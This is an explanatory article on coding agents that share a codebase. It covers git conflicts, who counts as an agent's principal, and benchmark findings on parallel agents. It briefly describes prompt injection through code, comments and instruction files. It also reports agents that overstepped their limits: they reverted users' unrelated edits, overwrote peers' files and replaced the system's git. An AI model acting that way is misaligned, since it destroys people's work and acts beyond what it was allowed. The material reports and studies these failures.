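# How a coding agent should treat another agent's work in a shared codebase

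## How several agents come to work in one repository

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and executing code. Developers give these agents whole tasks, and agents from different vendors, working for different people, now change the same software projects at the same time. Eventually one agent will come across another's work, and what it should do then depends partly on how programmers store and combine code.

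Suppose Maria and Tom work on a program that prints customer names, and each has an agent running in the same directory on the team's server. Maria wants the sorting to ignore capital letters, so that "adams" comes before "Baker". Her agent changes `sorted(names)` to `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` and starts writing tests. Meanwhile, Tom asks his agent for an option to sort from Z to A, and it changes the same line to `sorted(names, reverse=descending)` and adds a `descending` setting further up the file. When Maria's agent returns to the file ten minutes later, its edit is gone and the file contains code it didn't write.

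The pair of requests comes from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to show how two sensible changes can defeat each other. A single line would satisfy both people: `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)`. Neither agent wrote it, because each had seen only one request.

### The example in git

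The program is kept in a repository, which contains the project's files and their history, recorded by a tool called git. The copy of the files on disk, including changes nobody has saved to that history, is called the working tree. Both edits were made only in the working tree, so when the later one replaced the earlier one, git had no copy of what Maria's agent wrote.

To keep a change, an agent first puts it in the staging area, the selection of changes that will go into the next saved version. It then makes a commit, which stores that version along with a message, a date and an author's name. Sharing a directory causes trouble at this stage too. If Maria's agent put its own line back and staged the whole file, Maria's commit would include Tom's half-finished setting.

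A branch is a separate line of commits. If each agent had worked on its own branch in its own copy of the files, neither would have seen the other's edit that afternoon. The conflict would have appeared later, at the merge, when git combines two branches. Git can combine changes to different parts of a file without help, but here both branches would have changed the same line, so someone would have to resolve this textual conflict. A semantic conflict is harder to catch because the two changes merge and build but are wrong together. In another example from Mediratta and colleagues, one edit makes a lookup function return a list while the code that calls it expects a dictionary, and git reports no problem.

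Before merging, most teams publish the repository to a shared copy, called a remote. GitHub is the most popular host for remotes, according to Simon Willison's guide to using git with coding agents. There a developer or an agent opens a pull request, which proposes merging one branch's commits into another so that colleagues can review them first. The pull request usually starts the CI (continuous integration) pipeline, a series of automated builds, tests and checks. If Tom's version of the line had survived, Maria's test would fail at this point, because Python's default sorting puts "Baker" before "adams".

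### Agent, harness and principal

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and standing prompt. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka says that "agent" strictly means the decision-making loop and "harness" means the scaffold around it, though he admits to using the two terms loosely.

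UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* follow one step through the layers. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness checks the request against its policy and passes it to the operating system, which runs them. The result, say two failures and fourteen passes, goes back into the model's context, the text it works from, and the model picks its next step. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and answers. Nothing on disk changes until the harness acts. In the slides, a single typed request to fix a bug starts six processes, including a search, two test runs and a comparison with the last commit, so Maria may not know which commands have touched the directory she shares with Tom.

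So when Maria's agent comes back to the file, it works from the version that the harness last placed in its context, which can be ten minutes old. Some harnesses report later changes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code adds a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. But the note doesn't establish who changed the file. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a collection extracted from the program in June 2026, lists the note under the title "File modified by user or linter". Tom's agent is neither a user nor a linter, which is a tool that checks code and often rewrites it to a standard style.

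OpenAI made a similar assumption for Codex. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that forbids the model to revert existing changes it did not make, "since these changes were made by the user". The prompt also requires the model to stop and ask if unexpected changes appear while it is working. Stopping is a good rule for Maria's agent. But the reason given for not reverting changes is a guess, and it holds only when one person and one agent have the directory to themselves.

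The agent has little to check that guess against. Comparing the file with the last commit shows which lines changed but not who changed them. Maria or a colleague might have typed the new lines. They might also come from a peer agent (another agent in the same codebase that is not the agent's principal, a term explained below), from a formatting tool that Maria's agent started, or from an earlier session of the same agent. Anthropic describes each new Claude Code session as starting without the earlier conversation. As a result, according to the UT Austin slides, an agent cannot recognise its own earlier work. The slides warn students about agents that start a session by disparaging the last developer's code, when that developer was often the same agent.

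Commits are somewhat better evidence because they carry a name, but an agent on a developer's machine often commits under that developer's name. Claude Code adds a line crediting itself as co-author, but users can switch this off. Provenance, the record of who or what made a change, for whom and how, is therefore incomplete in the cases where an agent needs it.

In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a user described an agent that inspected the repository after each task, mistook edits by the user or another agent for its own accidents, and tried to revert them, even when they were in completely unrelated parts of the project. The user had not seen the same model, GPT-5.2, do this in Codex, and suspected a change in Cursor's prompt. This is one person's report, and the reply in the thread was that the behaviour was new to Cursor. The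 suspicion is still reasonable, because the harness supplies both the prompt and the information the model receives, so the same model may treat edits it didn't make differently in different products.

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should follow. Maria's agent has Maria as a principal, but not Tom. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and users. Other AI agents in a conversation can be "non-principal agents". Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous too, but it does not have to follow their instructions. Documents and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions inside them as information. Under these definitions, Maria's agent does not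 have to follow instructions from Tom's agent, whether they arrive in code, a comment or a direct message.

Under Anthropic's constitution, an agent can be a principal because principals are defined by their role. When one Claude delegates work to others, it acts as their operator or user. The results they send back are inputs and have no authority over the agent that receives them.

### One shared plan, or several principals

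In the more familiar way to run many agents, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts and gives each part to a subagent. If Maria had wanted both sorting features, her orchestrator would have seen both requests and could have planned the single line that meets them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a fuller, still experimental version in which a lead session and its "teammates" share a task list and send messages through a mailbox. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task at once.

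Agents working under one plan can still interfere with each other's work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) records a subagent that replaced a test file and a configuration file in a shared output directory with versions built on a different layout. Another subagent replaced the machine's own copy of git, and later checks in the same run used the altered program. *Relic* (2026) recounts an incident at the AI company Prime Intellect in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes in shared code, suspected interference from subagents, and gave the research advisors read-only instructions. In each case, the agents were working on the same overall job, so an orchestrator can look up what that job required or ask the person who set it.

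Maria and Tom have no such arrangement. Each sent an agent for their own reasons, and neither agent's plan mentions the other. Mediratta and colleagues call this setting "multi-agent by necessity". An orchestrator splits up work for convenience, since a single agent could in principle do all of it. But a single agent can receive separate people's requests only if somebody first collects them. Two colleagues can do this easily, but Mediratta and colleagues argue that in a codebase with thousands of contributors, a central collector would become a bottleneck, add delay, and stop all work if it failed.

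The vendors' coordination tools mostly don't cover this case. In every approach that Anthropic lists for running Claude Code in parallel, the workers are Claude sessions, and a different agent can take part only if someone connects it to Claude as a tool. If Tom uses Codex, his agent will not be on the task list. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises Codex users not to let two threads, or sessions, modify the same files. Maria can follow that advice for her own threads but not for Tom's, which she may not know exist.

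Talking helps only while the same parties remain. Suppose two agents agree to update from the main branch, rerun the tests and get a review before merging. *Relic* points out that if a third agent then replaces one of them, the agreement does not automatically bind the newcomer. Authority also matters when the agents have different principals. Maria's agent may believe that sorting from Z to A is a bad idea, but Maria's request gave it no authority to decide that for Tom.

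### Where the agents meet

Where an agent runs affects when it first sees a peer's work. A Codex thread in the cloud gets its own copy of the repository, so its changes reach other agents only after it publishes them. Agents in one local directory meet much sooner. Between them these arrangements give five places of encounter:

1. Uncommitted edits in the working tree. An agent may overwrite a peer's lines, removing or replacing them without settling whether anyone wanted them, and git has no copy to bring back.
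2. Commits and pull requests. Two changes may conflict textually and block a merge, or conflict semantically and go through unnoticed.
3. Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tell agents how to work in the repository. A careless edit to one can mislead every agent that later reads it.
4. CI results. An agent may take a failure that a peer caused for its own mistake, and "repair" code that was correct.
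5. Comments and messages. An agent may carry out a peer's request as if its own principal had made it.

Instruction files combine two of these hazards. Teams share them through version control, as Anthropic recommends for a project's CLAUDE.md, so they can conflict like any other file. The UT Austin course has students practise on one. Two commits rewrite the same line of CLAUDE.md, one telling agents to run focused tests after each edit and the other to run the full test suite before finishing. Both instructions are wanted, and the right answer keeps both. The files also carry unusual weight once an agent loads them. Codex passes the text of each AGENTS.md to the model in the form of a user's message, as OpenAI explains, so words that a peer agent committed last week can arrive looking like words from Maria. (Which instructions should win when several apply is a subject of its own.)

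CI results and comments matter more now that agents respond to them unprompted. One of the Claude Code prompts that Piebald extracted is for a scheduled job that revisits a pull request and fixes failures, addresses comments or resolves conflicts. Agents also routinely message each other directly. Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging* describes a feature that lets one Claude session warn another that a change has broken what the second is building on. Such a warning is useful, but it does not come from a principal.

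Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to exploit that. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. All five places in the list carry text, so any of them can carry an injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* names code, websites, documentation and search results as places where a coding agent can meet such text, and gives leaked code, a planted backdoor and deleted files as possible results. An agent can also mistake text for an instruction when there is no attacker. If Tom's agent left an honest note asking others to leave the sorting line alone, Maria's agent would make this mistake by obeying the note as an order when it should have weighed it as information.

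### What human teams already knew

Programmers had these problems long before agents. Database engineers call it a lost update when two people write to the same record and the second unknowingly overwrites the first's change. The software researcher Martin Monperrus applies the term to people and agents sharing a file, and collects examples from current editors. In one, the editor's autosave saves a new file as empty just before the agent writes to it. The agent finds that the file already exists and skips the rest of its writing, so the content is lost. Branches and merges are the usual protection. tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* describes git's working tree as "single-writer by assumption", and branches exist so that separate lines of work don't have to share one.

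Human teams also rely on memory and conversation, which their tools don't provide. Tom would remember that Maria was working on sorting, or see her name on a commit and go ask her about it. An agent that starts each session afresh has only what it can get from the files, the history and the harness, and the person named on a commit may never have read the code.

Agents have produced millions of pull requests, according to *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026), which cites large studies in which agents produce them faster than people do but have fewer accepted. Sarkar attributes the lower acceptance to a gap in coordination and trust, though weaker code could also explain it. There is clearer evidence that agents' pull requests overlap with other work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of the agent pull requests it studied were open at the same time as others. It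 also replayed merges between overlapping pairs, and a substantial share ended in textual conflict.

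## How often agents' changes collide

Most counts of collisions between agents cover only textual conflicts, because git can detect those without running the program. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* adds another category, build conflicts, between textual and semantic ones. Suppose Maria and Tom's program has a function, `find_customers(city)`, that returns a dictionary of customers keyed by ID number. Maria's agent changes the function while Tom's agent writes new code that uses it.

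Git stops a merge when it finds a textual conflict, such as two edits to the sorting line, but it doesn't detect build conflicts. Maria's agent might add a required second argument, `country`, to a function while Tom's agent writes a call to it in another file that supplies only the city. Git merges the files, but in a language such as Java the compiler then rejects Tom's call.

In a semantic conflict, the merged program also builds. Say Maria's agent changes the function to return a list instead of a dictionary, but Tom's code still looks up customer number 7 with `customers[7]`. Python accepts this for a list too, but returns the eighth customer because it counts from zero. Tom's screen then shows the wrong customer without an error message. A Java compiler would have caught this, so the same mistake can be a build conflict in one language and a semantic conflict in another.

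### Pull requests that are open together

The largest counts come from one dataset, which *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes. It covers 932,791 pull requests by five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (July 2026) uses the 33,596 pull requests from the 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Codex wrote about two thirds of these and Claude Code only 459.

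Data collection stopped on 1 August 2025, sixteen months ago and less than three months after Codex came out. The pull requests therefore come from much weaker models than the current ones, and from a time when few projects used agents from more than one vendor.

Of these pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request, but that figure mostly reflects busy projects. Only 40.2% of the repositories had any such overlap, and ten repositories supplied 91.4% of the 580,913 overlapping pairs. Different agents wrote the two pull requests in only 2,896 pairs (0.5%), but those pairs came from 122 repositories, about one in nine of those with any overlap.

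"Different agents" here means different products. If Maria and Tom both used Codex, the study would count their pull requests as a same-agent pair, even though each agent was working for a different person. The study therefore doesn't measure how often agents working for different people meet, which probably happens much more than 0.5% of the time.

The dataset also misses a lot of agent work. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), an earlier paper on the dataset, describes a separate search for each product, by a prefix on the branch name, a bot account or a line crediting Claude as co-author. That search can't find an agent that leaves no such mark, or one whose user commits straight to a branch without a pull request. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared the dataset with a separate search of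 commits and found that the dataset missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters that the commits revealed. The commit search missed nearly all the Codex adopters. A project where Maria commits with Claude Code and Tom opens pull requests with Codex could easily look like a project with one agent.

### Replaying the merges

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* replayed merges between overlapping pull requests to measure how many conflict. For each pair, the researchers fetched the latest commit on each branch, found the branches' most recent common ancestor, and had Git try to combine the changes made since then. They sampled one same-agent pair from each of 625 repositories and one cross-agent pair from each of the 122 that had any, so that the ten busiest projects would not dominate the result. Of the 747 pairs, 716 still had the commits needed for a replay.

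Git reported a textual conflict in 19.8% of the same-agent pairs and 41.7% of the cross-agent pairs. Across the 167 conflicting pairs, 57.6% of conflicts were content conflicts, in which both branches had changed the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one branch had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. The last two kinds are harder to settle by comparing lines, because someone has to decide whether the file should exist or which design to keep.

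Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicted files. Dependency lists, which many tools rewrite automatically and which people often blame for conflicts, made up 3.9%. However, 19.2% of the conflicting pairs had a conflict in at least one dependency list.

The gap between 19.8% and 41.7% may not reflect a penalty for mixing vendors. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik treated it as a clear difference in their July study but withdrew that reading in October. Their October paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026), compared same-vendor and mixed-vendor pairs within the 60 repositories that had a usable example of each.

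| Repositories compared | Same-agent pairs in conflict | Cross-agent pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 119 of 601 (19.8%) | 48 of 115 (41.7%) |
| The 60 with both kinds of pair | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |

Matching changes the answer because the first comparison is largely between different projects. A repository where people use several agents may also have more contributors, or a few central files that everyone edits, and its pull requests would then conflict more often whichever agents wrote them. The table fits this explanation, since even pairs from the same agent conflicted 28.3% of the time in the 60 mixed repositories, compared with 19.8% for the whole sample.

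A gap of 15 percentage points remains, but it comes from only 21 of the 60 repositories. In 15 of them, only the cross-agent pair conflicted, and in 6, only the same-agent pair did. In the other 39, the two pairs had the same outcome. If mixing agents made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8% of the time (exact McNemar test, p = 0.078), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

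Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the gap arises because some products conflict more than others, even when both agents in a pair are the same product. From those same-product rates alone, they would expect 37.4% of the cross-agent pairs to conflict, close to the 41.7% they observed. They no longer claim that mixing vendors increases conflicts. Sixty repositories are too few to rule that out, but a team has no good reason yet to standardise on one vendor to avoid conflicts.

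### Conflicts with a moving main branch

The reanalysis revealed a second problem with the replay. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two pull requests had edited none of the same files.

Two agents' branches can conflict in a file that only one of the agents edited if the branches started at different times. Say Maria's agent starts a branch on Monday. During the week a colleague merges a change to one of the files that Maria's agent is editing, and on Friday Tom's agent starts a branch from the updated code, which includes that change. If someone merges the two branches, git reports a conflict in a file that Tom's agent never touched, because Maria's branch clashes with the colleague's change.

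Subramanian and colleagues tested this explanation by applying each pull request's own edits to the common ancestor. They could do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. They couldn't tell how many of the 79 pairs included a pull request that already conflicted with the main branch, because the data don't include that branch's state at the time. The July study calls its rates a lower bound, which is correct for conflicts of all three layers together. But the rates are probably too high as a measure of how often two agents' own edits conflict textually.

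*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) directly measured conflicts with the base branch, which is the branch a pull request would merge into, usually the main one. It simulated 107,026 merges and found conflicts in 29,609, or 27.67%. These conflicts could be with any change that reached the base branch in the meantime, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The 27.67% can't be used to check the 19.8%, because a pull request can conflict with its base when no other agent is active, and two pull requests that each merge cleanly into the base can still conflict with each other.

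The rate also doesn't apply to agent pull requests in general. Ogenrwot and Businge used only those that were still open or had been closed without merging, about 15% of the full dataset. They left out merged ones because git doesn't preserve conflicts that a developer resolved before the merge. Stale and abandoned work is probably more common among unmerged pull requests, which would push the rate up.

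Larger pull requests conflicted more often, but most of the increase came at small sizes. About 9.9% of the smallest pull requests, with a median of 2 changed lines, conflicted. The rate was close to 30% at a median of 25 lines, levelled off at 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines, and fell slightly for the largest. Cutting a 150-line change to 50 lines therefore would not obviously help. Larger changes may also stay open longer, which gives the base branch more time to move, and the analysis doesn't separate this effect from that of size. It also doesn't adjust for size when comparing products, whose rates ran from about 15% for Copilot to about 32% for Codex.

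It is not clear that agents' changes conflict more often than people's do. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that study counted merges that developers actually carried out. Ogenrwot and Businge leave a direct comparison between agents and people in the same repositories to future work.

### Agents in one directory

Pull requests come from separate branches, so these studies don't cover cases like that of Maria's agent, whose uncommitted edit vanished from a shared directory. The closest evidence comes from subagents working on one job. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* ran July 2026 configurations of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks each and let them create subagents as they chose. Annotators read all 1,062 records and found 804 coordination failures across 650 of them.

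Problems with shared state and merging were the largest group, with 267 failures (33.2%). In 213 of these, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating. The most common pattern was one agent overwriting another agent's finished product (120 cases). Another 42 cases were collisions within a single file. For Codex, uncoordinated writes made up 62.9% of all failures.

The remaining 54 cases involved the environment around the code. In one, two Claude Code subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, `/tmp/t1`, for their own test data. The first subagent to do so kept testing with the other's files without noticing. Git would not have reported this, because the folder was outside the repository.

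These percentages are shares of failures, and shared-state problems affected at most a quarter of all runs. Many did no lasting damage. In the case of the replaced test and configuration files, the main agent noticed, reconciled the two versions and delivered a program that passed its test. The same repair would be harder for Maria's agent, which hasn't been given Tom's request. But the rate may not apply to colleagues' agents, which may be working far apart, whereas an orchestrator often sends its subagents into the same few files at once.

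### What a merge replay cannot detect

A clean replay shows only that git could combine the text. The two agents may still have done the same work. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 overlapping pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of those pairs had no edited file in common. Similar titles don't prove that the work was the same, but some of these pairs may have added the same feature in different places, and git would have merged both copies.

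Detecting semantic conflicts requires testing the combined program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that no compiler would catch. One agent speeds up a shop's price lookup by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and changes the existing update function to discard the copy when a price changes. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. The changes merge cleanly, but when the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the lookup still returns 100.

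Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of past pull requests to Django, a widely used Python web framework, and had agents redo the two tasks in each pair separately. They ran both tasks' tests on each patch alone and on the two patches combined, and counted a failure only if it first appeared in the combination. This happened in 1 of 834 runs. An earlier version of their grading had shown far more interference, partly because it tested each patch alone with only its own task's tests. If a patch by itself broke the other task's tests, the failure didn't show up until the combined run and was mistaken for a conflict.

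They then built cases where a conflict was likely. A script changed one of 12 Django helper functions, for instance by renaming it, while an agent that didn't know about the change wrote code that used the helper. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, or 97%, although git had merged every pair of changes without a textual conflict.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, produced the list-and-dictionary mismatch in a similar way. Two agents each wrote half the methods of a Python class, one told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. Even when the agents had a full description of every method, their combined code passed 58% of its tests, compared with 89% for a single agent that could also see how the class set up its data. With only the methods' names and parameters, the pass rate fell to 25% for the two agents and 56% for the single agent.

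None of these results shows how often semantic conflicts occur naturally. Chacón Sartori's instructions and Xia and colleagues' script created the disagreements on purpose. The Django history has the opposite bias, because developers and reviewers had probably made those changes compatible before merging them. The selection also excluded any pair with a textual conflict, about 36% of the candidates in one batch. Measuring the real rate would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

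## When two agents are given requests that clash

Nobody has measured how often people ask their agents for changes that clash, but researchers can construct such requests and see what agents do with them. Maria and Tom's requests are a simple case. Suppose this time each agent works on its own branch, so neither can erase the other's edit. Maria's agent makes the sorting ignore capital letters, Tom's agent adds the option to sort from Z to A, and a colleague merges the branches. Git accepts Tom's new `descending` setting, because only his branch changed that part of the file, but it stops at the line that both branches changed:

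```
<<<<<<< ignore-capitals
names = sorted(names, key=str.lower)
=======
names = sorted(names, reverse=descending)
>>>>>>> sort-descending
```

Say the customers are Baker, adams and Cole, and `descending` is on. The list should then read Cole, Baker, adams. Maria's line gives adams, Baker, Cole, because it ignores the setting. Tom's line gives adams, Cole, Baker, because Python's default order puts all capital letters before small ones, and reversing that order puts adams first. Keeping both lines doesn't help, since the second sort undoes the first. The colleague has to replace both with the line that satisfies both people:

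```
names = sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)
```

### The ParallACT benchmark

Mediratta and colleagues use the sorting requests to illustrate ParallACT, their 2026 benchmark for agents that share a codebase. It contains 155 pairs of requests for 11 open-source projects. One request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark for single coding agents. The other is a new request that a different developer might plausibly make of the same code. The researchers wrote 27 pairs by hand, and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the other 128 using those as examples.

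In 85 "contradictory" pairs, both requests need changes to the same code, and the two separate solutions fail when git or a script combines them. One pair concerns `isidentifier`, a function in the automation tool Ansible that checks whether a string is a valid variable name. The first request is for stricter rules that reject names with accented letters, such as `křížek`. The second is for an option to accept dotted names such as `foo.bar`. One agent rewrites the body of the function, while the other adds a parameter and a few lines to the old body. A solution to both requests splits a dotted name at the dots and applies the strict rules to each part.

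The label "contradictory" is slightly misleading, because the requests are compatible even though the edits contradict each other. Mediratta and colleagues kept a pair only if they had code that satisfied both requests.

The other 70 pairs are "complementary", meaning the two changes have to fit together, like the lookup function and the code that calls it. In a pair for the security scanner Vuls, one agent makes the program recognise a type of network switch, and the other makes it choose the right software names for a switch it has recognised. Neither change is much use for these switches without the other.

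A run is a joint success if the final code passes the tests for both requests or, in a complementary pair, a test of the two changes working together. The agents normally can't see these tests. When the agents work in parallel, the researchers combine their changes in three ways: applying both sets of edits, running a git merge, and using a small model to resolve any conflicts. The run succeeds if any of the three results passes.

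Mediratta and colleagues tested seven combinations of harness and model. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 ran on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The other six combinations ran on all 155 pairs. They used either Claude Code or Codex with one of three open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Both agents in a run used the same combination, so the results don't cover teams that mix vendors.

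The settings differ in when the agents work and what they know about each other. In a hand-off, the second agent starts from the files the first one left. In the parallel settings, both start from the original code and can't see each other's changes.

| Joint success | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight average, contradictory | Open-weight average, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
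| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| One hand-off | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, told that a peer exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, free messaging | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, messaging and the peer's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

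The open-weight averages include 70 pairs that Opus didn't attempt and that proved harder, so the columns don't rank the models.

### Working in parallel

Two Opus agents that didn't know about each other solved 16% of the contradictory pairs, compared with 62% for a single agent that had both requests. Weak coding explains little of this gap. Tested separately, the first agent's code met its own request 68% of the time and the second agent's 92%. If those successes were independent, both agents would succeed in about 63% of pairs, nearly the single agent's rate.

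Stronger evidence comes from a setting in which Mediratta and colleagues gave the agents their tests and let them run these as often as they liked. In the parallel runs, each Opus agent met its own request 98% of the time, but the combined code passed in only 38% of contradictory pairs. A single agent with both requests and both sets of tests reached 98%. Better models may therefore not close the gap if each still checks only its own principal's request.

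The drop was smaller for complementary pairs, from 86% to 57%. In 53% of the parallel failures on these pairs, the changes merged cleanly but used inconsistent names, function parameters or data formats.

Telling the agents that a peer existed raised Opus's results to 26% on contradictory pairs, a gain of five pairs out of 50, and to 60% on complementary ones. Neither gain was statistically significant. The open-weight average stayed at 19% on contradictory pairs and rose from 53% to 58% on complementary ones. The agents learned from the prompt only that another agent was working on "a related requirement", so Maria's agent would have no way to guess that Tom wants a `descending` option.

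Even a warning this vague can sometimes help when the requests divide the work naturally. In the Vuls pair, when the Opus agent handling software names didn't know it had a peer, it wrote its own code to recognise the switch, which clashed with the other agent's code. When both agents knew about each other, their combined code passed.

A single hand-off worked much better. Opus reached 54% and 77%, and the open-weight models on average matched or nearly matched a single agent given both requests. With only 35 complementary pairs, Opus's gain there, from 57% to 77%, fell just short of significance. The second agent still doesn't know the first request, but it can read the resulting code. Tom's agent would open the file, find `sorted(names, key=str.lower)` and add `reverse=descending` to it. In some hand-offs, though, the second agent deleted much of the first one's work.

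The hand-off also added little cost. Mediratta and colleagues measured cost in tokens, the units of text that models read and write, weighted roughly by price. On contradictory pairs, a hand-off between Opus agents cost 1.18 times as much as one agent doing both jobs, and unaware parallel work cost 1.17 times as much. For the open-weight models, the averages were 1.06 and 1.02. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost to 1.88 times for Opus and 1.95 for the open-weight models but did not improve joint success.

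With a hand-off, Tom's agent can't start until Maria's has finished, and Mediratta and colleagues point out that with a hundred agents, each might have to wait for 99 others. That is the worst case, because agents working on unrelated code don't need to queue. The order can matter too. When the open-weight agents swapped places, their success on contradictory pairs fell from 60% to 46%. It may be easier to add an option to rewritten code than to rewrite code while preserving a newly added option, as the Ansible pair would require.

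The parallel results may understate how well a team with a good reviewer would do, because the model that resolved conflicts was very weak. It has half a billion parameters, and Khatua, Zhu and colleagues explain in *CooperBench* (2026) that they trained it to clean up only trivial conflicts. It sees the conflicting lines and a few lines around them, but not the requests. Even so, for the open-weight models, unaware parallel success on contradictory pairs rose from 9% with a git merge to 19% with this resolver. ParallACT didn't test a strong model that receives both finished branches and both requests, which is closer to the position of Maria and Tom's colleague.

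### Why messages helped so little

In the messaging settings, an agent could send its peer a note at any time but had to run a command to read the replies. In the "set points" version, the agent was also told to announce its plan before starting, report each significant change, and check for messages before finalizing an interface.

Both versions gave the open-weight models small but statistically clear gains across the six combinations. Opus did best with both set points and a separate inbox for each agent, reaching 32% and 77%. This setup cost 2.23 times as much as a single agent on contradictory pairs and 1.39 times as much on complementary ones.

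On contradictory pairs, 88% of the Opus agents' conversations dealt with the code both agents needed, and 59% reached a concrete agreement on names, parameters or who would edit what. On complementary pairs, the figures were 76% and 74%.

But about a third of the messages were never read, and only 21% to 23% were read before the recipient's first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents tended to check for messages at the start and end of their work, so a warning sent in between had little effect. Tom's agent might write early on that it was about to add a `descending` option, and Maria's agent might see this only after finishing its own version.

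Among contradictory runs in which the agents had agreed on something concrete, 61% still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. Suppose Maria's and Tom's agents both decide to write the joint sorting line. One writes `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)` and the other writes `sorted(names, reverse=descending, key=str.lower)`. The lines do the same thing, but git reports a conflict because the text differs. Mediratta and colleagues found runs that failed over differences as small as quotation marks or the order of imports. In other runs, each agent left the merging to its peer, or both avoided the contested code.

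The agents therefore need to agree on who will write the code as well as on its design. They agreed on who would write it much more often when each agent's prompt included the other's request. With that information, Opus's joint success rose to 56% and 83%, close to that of a single agent. In 85% of the contradictory conversations, the agents named an owner for the contested code, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to fewer than a fifth.

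Runs in which the agents named an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about seven of the 48 such conversations had no owner, and 29% of seven is two runs. Agents may also find it easier to name an owner when the task is simple. The drop in merge conflicts is better evidence for the practice, since there are no competing versions of a function to merge when only one agent writes it.

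The setting also changed more than what the agents knew about each other's requests. The agents could wait up to 90 seconds for a reply, and their prompt included two facts that the ordinary messaging prompts left out: someone would merge their changes, and both requests had to hold afterwards. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement, and so could the extra work, since these runs cost 2.74 times as much as a single agent on contradictory pairs. The open-weight models reached only 48% on those pairs, below the 60% they got from a much cheaper hand-off.

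In 15% of the runs, one agent implemented both requests and the other withdrew. Mediratta and colleagues object that this can't work for a whole company, because one agent can't do everyone's work. But it is the obvious solution for a single line of sorting code. Maria's agent could write, "I'm changing the sorting line to ignore capitals. I'll add your option there too, so please leave that line to me." The message gives the purpose of the edit and names an owner for the line, so Tom's agent can continue with the rest of its task.

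### Agents that know they are teammates

In January 2026, Khatua and colleagues had already found that agents did much worse in pairs than alone. Their benchmark, CooperBench, has 652 pairs of features for 12 open-source libraries. The agents know from the start that they have a partner, and each works in its own copy of the code. Their prompt includes an instruction to prevent merge conflicts by agreeing on exact files and line numbers.

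The study used models from 2025. GPT-5 completed both features in 48% of pairs when one agent had both tasks and in 28% when two agents had one task each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47% to 26%, and MiniMax-M2's from 36% to 14%. In a small trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages made no measurable difference to success, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. They did help the agents avoid editing the same lines. With a plain git merge, GPT-5 succeeded 13.9% of the time without messages and 20.4% with them. But the more forgiving merge methods raised both figures to 27.9%, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that a tool could resolve anyway.

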